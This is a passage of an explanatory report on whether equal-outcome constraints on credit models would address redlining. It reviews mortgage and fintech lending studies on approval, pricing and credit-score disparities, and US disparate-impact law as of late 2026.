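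Many studies of mortgages have no repayment data and predict lenders' past decisions instead. The public records that Samad and colleagues used include refused applicants, which makes them good for measuring gaps in approvals, but they lack defaults and credit scores. In such a study, a model is accurate if it matches lenders' past decisions. If those lenders had refused everyone in a Black district, the most accurate model would do the same, and any constraint that led to approvals there would appear to reduce accuracy. The measured loss of accuracy would be largest where redlining had been most thorough, whether or not the refused applicants would have repaid.

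A lender could find out by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and recording who repays. This would cost money, but perhaps less than adopting a constraint without knowing its effects. In the four-band example, 100 trial loans in the 75 percent band would lose 250 on average, a third of what parity would cost.

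## Studies of real lending: whether automated credit redlines and whether a constraint would fix it

Evidence from actual loans is mixed on whether automated credit redlines. Automated underwriting of US mortgages leaves a wide approval gap between Black and White applicants, but differences in credit records, debts and down payments account for most of it. The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger for interest rates. None of the studies below covers a lender that had adopted an equal-outcome constraint, so they show which disparities a constraint would act on, but not what happens after a lender imposes one.

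### Why approval, default and profit gaps can disagree

Researchers who suspect a lender of discrimination usually compare its approval rates, default rates or profits across groups. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same lender.

The lender in the earlier example, with four bands of applicants, earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 40 on a default. It approves everyone in the 95 and 85 percent bands of group A, who make up 70 percent of the group. Of these borrowers, 9.3 percent default, and the average profit is 5.36 per loan. The table shows the same figures for group B under three policies.

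| Policy toward B | Approval rate | Default rate of borrowers | Profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff as A | 40% | 10.0% | 5.00 |
| Only the 95 percent band | 20% | 5.0% | 7.50 |
| Same approval rate as A | 70% | 16.4% | 1.79 |

The lender treats everyone alike by using the same cutoff, but B's lower approval rate looks like discrimination against B, while its higher default rate and lower profit look like favoritism toward B. All three gaps arise because more of A's applicants are in the safest band. This problem is called inframarginality, and it occurs because averages include many borrowers who were never close to refusal. The lender's standard is the lowest chance of repayment it will accept from each group, which here is 85 percent for both.

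Outcome tests, which look for discrimination in how loans turn out, can work when the lender's standards for the two groups differ widely. If the lender accepts only B's 95 percent band, B's borrowers default about half as often as A's, which shows that they had to meet a higher standard. But if it also accepts 150 of the 200 people in B's 85 percent band, default rates and profits per loan are the same in both groups, even though the lender has refused 50 people it would have accepted in A.

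Profit is a better guide when the lender sets each interest rate according to risk. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8 percent on one-year loans and loses the whole sum on a default. It has to charge 12.5 percent to people with a 4 percent risk and 20 percent to people with a 10 percent risk. If its estimates are right, it earns 8 percent on both groups, so a difference in risk no longer causes a difference in profit. If the people charged 20 percent default 12 percent of the time, the return on their loans falls to 5.6 percent, and if they default 8 percent of the time, it rises to 10.4 percent. A group whose loans earn unusually high returns is therefore probably paying too much for its risk. The economist Gary Becker first proposed this test.

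### Human and automated decisions on mortgages

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, ask whether lenders treat applicants with the same risk factors differently because of race. Their data cover nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 (working-paper version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo 2024).

In all of these cases, the lender had run the application through an automated system belonging to the Federal Housing Administration, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The systems estimate risk from factors such as payment history, debts and savings, and they are not allowed to use race, neighborhood or ZIP code. The systems make recommendations, but a human underwriter makes the final decision and may apply stricter standards, known as overlays.

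Lenders refused 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of White applicants. The automated recommendations left out race and neighborhood, but the gap would have been about the same if lenders had followed them exactly. Lenders would have refused fewer people in every group. Black applicants had credit scores that averaged more than 40 points lower, and they tended to have lower incomes, smaller down payments and more debt relative to income.

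The table shows how far the gap in refusals narrows, in percentage points, as Bhutta and colleagues compare increasingly similar applicants.

| What the applicants have in common | Black–White gap | Hispanic–White gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Recommendation, credit score, debts, down payment, lender and other details | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With similar controls, Munnell and colleagues had found an unexplained gap of about 8 points in the early 1990s.

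Even the last 2 points may not reflect discrimination by the lender. The automated systems also recommend Black applicants 1.5 points less often than White applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Since the systems cannot use race, they must be responding to something missing from the researchers' data, such as savings. Bhutta and colleagues then ranked the 100 largest lenders by how often they refused White applicants with given characteristics. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained gaps for Black applicants, and the least strict had almost none. This would happen if strict lenders held everyone to extra standards that Black applicants meet less often. Borrowers from the stricter lenders also fell behind on their loans less often. Online lenders, which rely less on human judgment, had unexplained gaps at least as large as other lenders'.

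The study takes credit scores as given, so it cannot show whether the scores are fair. Bhutta and colleagues also warn that strict overlays may not be fully justified when the government carries most of the credit risk, so the overlays could be a form of disparate impact.

An equal-outcome constraint with a four-fifths tolerance would change nothing for this market as a whole, because approval rates of 82 and 92 percent give an adverse impact ratio of about 0.9, above the 0.8 threshold. Exact parity would mostly change decisions about applicants with weaker credit records. A lender that approved people against the automated recommendation might have to keep those loans, because Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac might not buy them.

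### The price of a mortgage

The Federal Reserve's definition of redlining covers unequal loan terms as well as approvals. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examines interest rates on mortgages that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had turned into securities or that the Federal Housing Administration had insured. This backing covers most of the loss from a default, so credit risk should not explain why one of two equally risky borrowers pays more.

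Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than others with equivalent risk, particularly in neighborhoods with a large minority population. They estimated that this cost those borrowers more than $450 million a year in total. Online lenders, which rely on automation, had disparities similar to other lenders' on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mortgages, but smaller ones on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, both for mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

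Other economists think the gap is smaller, so researchers disagree considerably about its size as well as its cause. Comparing interest rates alone can mislead, because a borrower can pay an upfront fee, called discount points, to get a lower rate. *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown* (Hollier, 2020) reports Federal Reserve research that found rates 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic borrowers, who paid fewer discount points in exchange. Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained differences of 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, worth $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. At $2 a month, the extra cost to borrowers would reach $450 million a year only across nearly 19 million loans.

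A constraint on approval rates would leave all of these borrowers paying the same interest as before. If a lender charges more in neighborhoods where people have fewer alternatives, even a perfect model of default would not stop that practice. To end it, the lender would have to change how it sets prices, for instance by charging the same rate for the same risk in every neighborhood.

### An audit of a fully automated lender

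Coots and colleagues applied Becker's test to an online platform that makes unsecured personal loans. Their data included monthly repayments on 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and every variable the platform's risk model used. The platform also supplied estimates of each borrower's race, based on BISG, and sex, based on first name.

Their measure of profit was the internal rate of return. This is the annual rate r at which a borrower's future repayments, discounted for the time the lender waits for them, are worth exactly the sum lent:

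Sum lent = Σ (repayment in month m) / (1 + r)^(m/12)

| Group | Average annual rate charged | Default rate | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

The results for Hispanic borrowers show why a gap in default rates is weak evidence. They defaulted more often than White borrowers but paid more interest, and the lender earned about the same on their loans. Black borrowers also paid more interest than White borrowers, but not enough to cover the lender's higher losses on their loans. They therefore look disadvantaged if we compare interest rates but favored if we compare profits. Women paid almost the same rate as men and defaulted less, so the lender earned more on their loans.

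The platform's return targets for Black borrowers and men were among its highest, so its policy of aiming for higher returns on riskier loans, which could produce gaps in profit without any error, should have made loans to these groups more profitable. Coots and colleagues also considered whether the gaps arose because Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. Using 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, they estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan originally requested, and found that loans to the same groups would still have been less profitable.

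The remaining explanation was error in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its own scores, so Coots and colleagues built a group-blind model from the same inputs. It clearly underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's own model seems to have made the same errors, since among people charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

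When Coots and colleagues added race and sex to the inputs, the model's default estimates matched actual defaults in every group. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so the model was hardly better at identifying which individuals would default. It mainly raised or lowered the estimates for whole groups. If the platform adopted it, approvals would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 for men, and rise by 1.5 for women and about 1 for White, Hispanic and Asian applicants. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men. These figures are illustrative, because fair lending law forbids such a model.

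For women, a constraint that raised approvals would therefore work in the same direction as more accurate scoring, but for Black applicants it would work in the opposite direction. It would not correct interest rates for either group, and that is where Coots and colleagues found the disparity.

The audit does not rule out redlining in the platform's approvals. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans fairly and still pass the test.

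### Lenders that move to machine learning

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues asked who would benefit if mortgage lenders replaced traditional statistical models with machine learning. They predicted defaults on US mortgages with both kinds of model and compared the results for each borrower.

A more accurate model lowers interest rates for some borrowers and raises them for others. Suppose a traditional model gives two people a 10 percent risk of default, but their true risks are 6 and 14 percent. A lender that wants to earn 8 percent would charge both of them 20 percent. If it used machine learning to estimate the true risks, it would charge the safer borrower 14.9 percent and the riskier one 25.6 percent. Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately unlikely to benefit from the change. In their simulation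 of the mortgage market, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates both between groups and within them.

Fuster and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a machine-learned model could widen differences between groups. It is more flexible, so it can find relations between the inputs and default that a simple formula misses. It can also use the permitted inputs to infer an excluded characteristic such as race. They attribute the wider differences mainly to flexibility, so removing proxies would not undo most of the effect.

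More sophisticated models may affect approvals differently from prices. Bhutta and colleagues cite this research as evidence that such models could slightly reduce gaps in denials. A lender that monitored only approval rates could conclude that its new model was fairer even though Black and Hispanic borrowers paid relatively more.

### Noisier scores for minority applicants

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how well a common credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default for different groups. They linked TransUnion records on 50 million people to data on their homes, mortgages and social characteristics. For applicants who were refused a mortgage, they checked whether the person later defaulted on another debt, such as a car loan. Measured mainly by AUC, the score was 7 to 9 percent less accurate for minority and low-income applicants than for others.

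Blattner and Nelson tried to reduce the difference in accuracy between groups by fitting a separate model for each group and by giving some groups more influence during training. Neither step helped meaningfully, even with machine learning and hundreds of inputs. The problem was mostly in the credit records. Minority and low-income applicants tended to have fewer loans, shorter histories and less varied accounts. These features, together with past defaults, explained about half of the difference, and the rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default.

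Poor information can raise one group's approvals and lower another's. Suppose the four-band lender cannot tell the 85 percent band from the 75 percent band. In group A, the 500 people in the two bands have an average repayment rate of 81 percent, just above break-even. The lender approves them all, and A's approval rate rises from 70 to 90 percent. In group B, the average is 79 percent, so the lender refuses all 500 and B's approval rate falls from 40 to 20 percent. The 200 people in B's 85 percent band no longer get loans because their records look like those of riskier people.

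To estimate how much this matters in practice, Blattner and Nelson identified borrowers close to the cutoff using the examinations that regulators carry out under the Community Reinvestment Act. Banks lend more in eligible areas just before an examination, and the extra borrowers are people they would otherwise have narrowly refused. If the banks' screening were useless, those borrowers would default as often as the average borrower. The larger the difference in default rates, the more the banks must know about their applicants. Studying marginal borrowers directly avoids the problem of inframarginality.

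In one model of the mortgage market, the random error in minority applicants' credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise in that model would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to creditworthy people who had been wrongly refused.

A constraint can also raise approvals in a group with poor records, but it does not help the lender identify whom to approve. Suppose the lender can separate the 85 and 75 percent bands in A but not in B, where records are too poor, so it approves 70 percent of A and 20 percent of B. To reach parity, it would have to approve all 500 people in B's two middle bands, including 300 who are below break-even, and would lose 250 on them. With better records, it could approve only the 200 who are above break-even and gain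 500, but B's approval rate would reach only 40 percent.

### Credit scores and later repayment

In *Credit Access in the United States* (2025), Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. In 2020, the average VantageScore 4.0 was 746 for Asian, 719 for White, 670 for Hispanic and 621 for Black Americans. Whether those scores are biased against Black people depends on the definition of bias.

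Judged by calibration, credit scores are biased in favor of Black people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on some debt in the next four years, compared with 47 percent of White people and 39 percent of Asian people. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited therefore seems to have made a common error. But among people who did not fall behind in those four years, Black people had scores 71 points lower than White people on average. Even among those with no late payments between 1997 and 2020, the difference in 2012 was about 13 points. The score uses only the credit file, so this difference must come from other entries, such as balances or the age of accounts.

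The two results are compatible. A Black borrower who will repay finds it harder to qualify, and a lender that lowers its cutoff for Black applicants as a group will still lose more than the scores predict. The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues implies that no imperfect score could remove both biases while the groups default at different rates. Equal opportunity is a more direct remedy than parity for the unfairness to people who will repay.

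The miscalibration may not extend to mortgages. Bakker and colleagues note that Blattner and Nelson did not find it among borderline applicants for home loans. They suggest that mortgage lenders may use information beyond the score that offsets the error.

Most of the gap in scores reflects missed payments that begin early in adult life. In a revised version of the study, Bakker and colleagues report that 73 percent of Black people had a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report by age 30, compared with 36 percent of White people. Income and wealth accounted for at most 10 to 35 percent of such gaps between groups. From people whose families moved during their childhood, they estimate that growing up in a place causes about half of the differences in delinquency between hometowns. A lender that first sees these people as adult applicants can change how it responds to the difference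 in risk, but it can't change the childhood conditions that helped produce that difference.

### Which causes a constraint on applicants can reach

If a model uses proxies to penalize a group beyond its actual risk, an equal-outcome constraint can restore some of the lost approvals, which would be its most direct use against redlining. But proxies do not seem to explain most of the gaps in these studies. The automated mortgage systems exclude neighborhood and still produce a gap of about 9 points, and Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the effect of machine learning to the models' flexibility. The clearest evidence that neighborhood matters, from Bartlett and colleagues, concerns prices. Proxies may matter more at lenders that no researcher has audited.

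Where poor data causes unequal approval rates, a constraint can even out the rates without fixing the data, though it might improve the data over time. People who cannot borrow do not build a credit record, so a refusal today makes the next lender's estimate less precise. Loans made under a constraint would produce some of the missing records. The benefit depends on whether the borrowers repay. Bakker and colleagues suspect that many thin credit files result from missed payments in early adulthood, which cut people off from further credit. If so, more lending to people with a high risk of default could leave them with worse records.

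A constraint can also override real differences in risk, with the losses described in earlier sections, but equal access to loans does not by itself equalize repayment. US student loans are a rough test, since students can get them whatever their credit score. In 2020, Black adults aged 35 to 42 had an average of $18,880 in student debt, compared with $10,020 for White adults, and student loans were one of the main sources of early missed payments. However, these loans also go to students whose courses do not raise their earnings, while a lender under a constraint could still choose the safest applicants in each group.

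The Community Reinvestment Act is a closer example of pressure on lending outcomes. Banks make extra loans before their examinations under the Act, which shows that such pressure can bring credit to particular places, at least for a time. But the examinations do not require equal approval rates, and the increase does not show what permanently equal rates would do.

A constraint on approval rates does not cover people who never apply. Lenders usually run a quick credit check when someone asks about a mortgage, and they may discourage people with low scores from applying. Bhutta and colleagues looked for racial bias at this stage by comparing the number of credit checks with the number of applications. Among people with similar scores, Black borrowers were somewhat more likely than White borrowers to go on to apply, and Hispanic borrowers somewhat less likely. They found no consistent evidence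 that lenders discouraged minority borrowers more. However, their data covered only people who already had a mortgage, so the result is little evidence about first-time buyers. They also cite an experiment by Hanson and colleagues in which some lenders did not respond to initial inquiries from minority borrowers.

Many people probably exclude themselves by not applying. The gap between average Black and White credit scores is about 40 points among mortgage applicants but 98 points in the whole population. These figures come from different scores and years, but Bakker and colleagues also found a smaller gap among people with mortgages. In a 2019 national survey cited by Bhutta and colleagues, Black and Hispanic respondents were two to three times as likely as White respondents to fear that a lender would refuse them.

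A constraint could give lenders a reason to discourage applications from B. The four-band lender approves 400 of the 1,000 applicants from B. If it talked 429 of the other 600 out of applying, it would approve 400 of 571, or 70 percent, and match its approval rate in A without making any more loans.

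## Legal exposure for lenders that leave disparities in place

As of December 2026, a US lender whose model approves one group much less often than another faces little risk from most federal regulators unless they find evidence of intentional discrimination. Borrowers and states can still sue. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims in mortgage lending since 2015, but it has never decided whether federal law allows them for other kinds of credit. Several states also have their own laws. An approval gap alone does not normally make a lender liable, because the lender can defend its model as a legitimate way to predict repayment, but it can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative exists.

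### Mortgages after *Inclusive Communities*

The leading case is *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. A Dallas nonprofit had complained that a Texas agency gave too many tax credits to low-income housing projects in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few to projects in White suburbs. One section of the act makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. The Court read those words as covering a policy's consequences as well as its motive. It held that the section on mortgages also allows disparate-impact claims, although that section does not mention consequences.

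The Court also set limits that make these claims hard to win. A plaintiff who relies on a statistical gap must identify a policy that caused it. The Court called this a "robust causality requirement" and said it protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create.

Lower courts disagree about what counts as causing a disparity. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), the Fourth Circuit allowed a claim against a landlord who demanded immigration documents, because the demand excluded Latino tenants more often than others. In *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property* (2019), the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim against landlords who refused tenants with housing vouchers, most of whom were Black, reasoning that the landlords had not caused that imbalance. A lender that refuses everyone with a credit score under 620 could face the same disagreement. Under the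 Fourth Circuit's approach, a plaintiff could show that the cutoff excludes Black applicants more often than others. Under the Fifth Circuit's, the lender could answer that it did not cause the difference in scores. That answer would be weaker if the lender's own model overestimated the risk of Black applicants, because the lender would then have created part of the disparity.

The second limit concerns quotas. The Court warned that if statistics alone could establish liability, companies would adopt "numerical quotas", which would raise serious constitutional questions. It also told judges to focus on removing the unlawful practice and to use race-neutral means where they can. A court that found a credit model unlawful would therefore be more likely to order the lender to drop an input or replace the model than to equalize approval rates.

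The Inclusive Communities Project eventually lost its case in 2016, when the trial court ruled that the group had not shown which specific policy caused the disparity.

### Whether the law on other credit covers disparate impact

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main federal law against discrimination in credit cards, car loans and personal loans. It forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", meaning disparate-impact liability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended the regulation in a rule published on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21. The regulation now states that the act does not provide for an effects test.

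The CFPB's main argument in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) is that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims where a statute refers to the effects of an action. The employment law uses the words "otherwise adversely affect", and the Fair Housing Act uses "otherwise make unavailable". The credit act has no such phrase. The CFPB also relies on *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a case about age discrimination at work. The justices allowed disparate-impact claims under a provision that mentions effects, but most agreed that a neighboring provision without such language does not allow these claims.

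The mortgage section of the Fair Housing Act is the hardest counterexample for the Bureau, because it also lacks effects language and the Supreme Court still read it to cover disparate impact. The Bureau replies that the same section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics, an exemption that would be pointless if using neutral factors could never lead to liability. By contrast, the exemptions in the credit act permit practices such as asking about an applicant's marital status, which might otherwise be disparate treatment. The statutes do differ in this way, but the Bureau acknowledges that Congress added the appraiser exemption long after it wrote the original section.

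Opponents of the rule rely heavily on the credit act's history. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee wrote that courts may consider "the effects of a creditor's practices" as well as the creditor's motives, and cited the Supreme Court's early disparate-impact cases as a guide. Opponents also note that punitive damages under the act depend partly on the extent to which a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. They also point out that Congress considered but did not pass bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the act to intentional discrimination. The Bureau answers that a committee report cannot override the text, that the damages clause may refer to different degrees of intent, and that a failure to amend a law is weak evidence of what it means.

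Appeals courts have rarely examined whether the act covers disparate impact. According to the Bureau, the Ninth Circuit in 1982 and the Fifth Circuit in 1987 found that it does, but neither analyzed the act's wording, and the Supreme Court later vacated the Fifth Circuit's decision on other grounds. Two other circuits assumed that the act covers disparate impact without deciding. The Bureau cites no court that has rejected such claims under the act. Plaintiffs can therefore point to favorable decisions, but those decisions contain little analysis that would bind or persuade a court today.

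The Bureau also argued that disparate-impact liability encourages lenders to balance their decisions by race and discourages them from trying new models. Opponents responded that the Bureau had given no examples of lenders balancing decisions by race. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

The new rule still covers intentional discrimination through proxies. Under its official commentary, neutral criteria violate the act if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. A lender would therefore break the law if it used ZIP codes to keep out Black applicants, but probably not if its model gave weight to ZIP codes because they predicted default.

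If a lender discovers that its model uses ZIP code as a proxy for race and keeps using the model, a plaintiff could present that knowledge as evidence of intent to discriminate. But in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts apply that standard to credit, knowing about a disparity would not be enough to prove intent.

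### The lawsuits against the Regulation B rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI challenged the rule in federal court in Washington on May 27, 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). BLDS and SolasAI sell statistical analysis or software, so they have a commercial interest in lenders continuing to test for disparities. The plaintiffs argue in their complaint (NFHA, 2026) that the rule is contrary to fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts.

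According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that the Bureau acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers and did not follow the required procedures, and that the rule is invalid because of how the Bureau's acting director was appointed.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They challenge the end of disparate-impact liability and two other changes. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which regulators had used against lenders that avoided opening branches or advertising in Black neighborhoods. The other restricts special purpose credit programs, which lend to groups that lack access to credit.

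These cases may not settle whether the credit act covers disparate impact, because a court could strike down the rule over a procedural mistake or the director's appointment. The old regulation would then return, but with less authority than it once had. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, which weakens both the old regulation and the new one.

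### The federal withdrawal from enforcement

Federal agencies used to obtain large settlements with disparate-impact claims. Ally, a car lender, agreed to pay $98 million in 2013. Honda's finance company agreed to pay $24 million in 2015, and Toyota's agreed to pay up to $21.9 million in 2016. In all three cases, the government objected to policies that let car dealers raise borrowers' interest rates at their discretion. The settlements indicate what a lender could once expect to pay for leaving a disparity in place, although none of the cases concerned credit models.

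President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. It declares a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to give such cases low priority. It also directs the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose this liability. The order does not change the federal statutes or stop private plaintiffs from suing.

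OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025) reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many state-chartered banks, removed disparate impact from its examination manual in August 2025. Its examiners now look only for disparate treatment.

On August 7, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit act against many nonbank lenders, announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. The announcement, *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, argues that companies can reliably avoid such claims only by balancing their outcomes by race. It also criticizes BISG and the four-fifths rule, two of the usual tools for measuring disparities. The FTC will still bring disparate-treatment cases, including ones in which a neutral policy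 hides an intent to discriminate.

Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that the FTC also applied its new position to old cases, modifying the compliance obligations in three earlier settlements. But the statement does not bind the FTC, so future commissioners could return to the earlier policy.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has gone less far in its regulations. Its 2013 rule explains how to prove disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. HUD adopted a version more favorable to defendants in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked that version before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 approach in 2023. On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove the rule. This would leave the standards to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD proposes to rescind Fair Housing Act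 disparate impact regulations* (2026). A later HUD document still describes the removal as a proposal.

Disparate-impact claims over mortgages would survive the removal of the HUD rule, because they depend on the Supreme Court's reading of the statute. But they would become less predictable, since courts could differ more about what each side has to prove. HUD is already less likely to bring such cases itself. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that HUD will give priority to claims of intentional discrimination.

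### Private suits and time limits

Borrowers and rejected applicants can sue under the Fair Housing Act within two years and under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act within five. Both federal acts let plaintiffs recover actual losses and legal costs. The Fair Housing Act does not cap punitive damages, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act caps them at $10,000 for an individual. For a class action, the cap is $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

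The five-year limit means a lender cannot judge its exposure by current federal policy alone. An applicant it refuses in December 2026 can sue until December 2031, almost three years after the next president takes office. By then, new officials may have returned to the old interpretation, or the Supreme Court may have decided the question.

The credit act protects anyone who conformed in good faith to an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could raise this defense for refusals since July 21, 2026, but a court would have to decide whether leaving a disparity in place counts as conforming to a rule that only describes what the act does not prohibit. The defense would not cover refusals before that date, when the regulation still included the effects test, or claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

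Private plaintiffs face serious practical obstacles. A rejected applicant usually cannot see how the lender's model treats other people. Outside mortgage lending, a plaintiff would also have to obtain the lender's records and estimate each applicant's race. A state attorney general can often demand such records before suing.

### State law and settlements

States have become the main government enforcers of disparate-impact law. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cites New York and Illinois laws, independent of federal law, that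 courts and state agencies have applied to disparate impact in credit. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful in that state.

The clearest example involving a credit model is a Massachusetts settlement announced in July 2025, in which the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims about its automated underwriting. The state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly lowered the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants. This resembles redlining, except that a reliable borrower gets a worse score because of other people who attended the same college rather than people who live in the same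 neighborhood. Campbell also objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card. Earnest agreed to test its models and set up a system for overseeing them.

The Earnest case shows that a state can act against a lender for failing to look for disparities as well as for causing them. It is weaker evidence of what a court would decide, because it ended in a settlement. The attorney general also relied partly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an argument that would be harder to make under the new federal rule.

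New Jersey has the most detailed state disparate-impact rule, which its Division on Civil Rights adopted on December 15, 2025. The rule covers home lending and automated decisions. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. According to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), the association objects that a plaintiff could use national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and would not have to show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. In housing and home lending, the business would also have to prove that it had no less discriminatory way to reach its goal.

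The association argues that these terms conflict with *Inclusive Communities* and that the safest way to comply would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids. It asks the court to strike down the rule, arguing that it violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and that federal law overrides it. No judge had ruled when Romero reported on the case. If the court agrees that federal law overrides the rule, lenders could use the same argument against disparate-impact laws in other states.

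In California, someone challenging a mortgage model would have a stronger claim than someone challenging a model for car loans. The state's Fair Employment and Housing Act covers housing finance and allows claims based on a discriminatory effect without proof of intent. A business can defend a practice that is necessary to its operation and effectively serves a significant need, but a court must also consider feasible alternatives. Outside housing, the state's main civil rights law for businesses is the Unruh Act, which generally requires proof of intentional discrimination, as the California Supreme Court held in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991).

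In 2024, Colorado tried to regulate the models directly by passing an artificial intelligence act. The act would require companies that use AI for important decisions, including lending, to assess their systems regularly and take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It counts unlawful differences in impact as discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce it. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 after companies pressed them to revise it. The terms were still in dispute, so a lender should check the current version.

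The table compares the deadlines for private suits under the main laws.

| Law | Credit covered | Status of disparate-impact claims | Deadline for a private suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | Home loans | Allowed | 2 years |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All credit | Disputed | 5 years |
| Massachusetts consumer protection law | Consumer loans | Attorney general has brought them | 4 years |
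| New Jersey law, under the 2025 rule | Home loans | Allowed, but under challenge | 2 years |
| California housing law | Home loans | Allowed | 2 years |

### Whether lenders have a duty to search for alternatives

The Earnest settlement and New Jersey's rule pressure lenders to look for less discriminatory models themselves. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that every lender should be required to do this before using a model with unequal outcomes.

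Black and colleagues start from model multiplicity, which makes it likely that some less discriminatory model is as accurate as the lender's. They argue that a lender cannot defend its model as necessary if it could have found such an alternative with reasonable effort. The lender is also much better placed to search than a rejected applicant, because it has the data and already tests many versions of its model.

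They would therefore make a reasonable search part of the lender's defense. The lender would have to show, for example, that it had compared the disparities of models with different inputs. A plaintiff could still win by presenting an alternative the lender had missed.

This proposal would change the usual federal approach, in which the plaintiff has to find a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues note that courts have not always required this. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), an employment case, the Fourth Circuit required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court described the plaintiff's burden but did not rule out a similar duty for the employer. Congress then placed the burden on plaintiffs in employment cases in 1991, and HUD did the same for housing in 2013. This history shows that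 courts could adopt the proposal, but it does not establish that lenders already have this duty under federal law.

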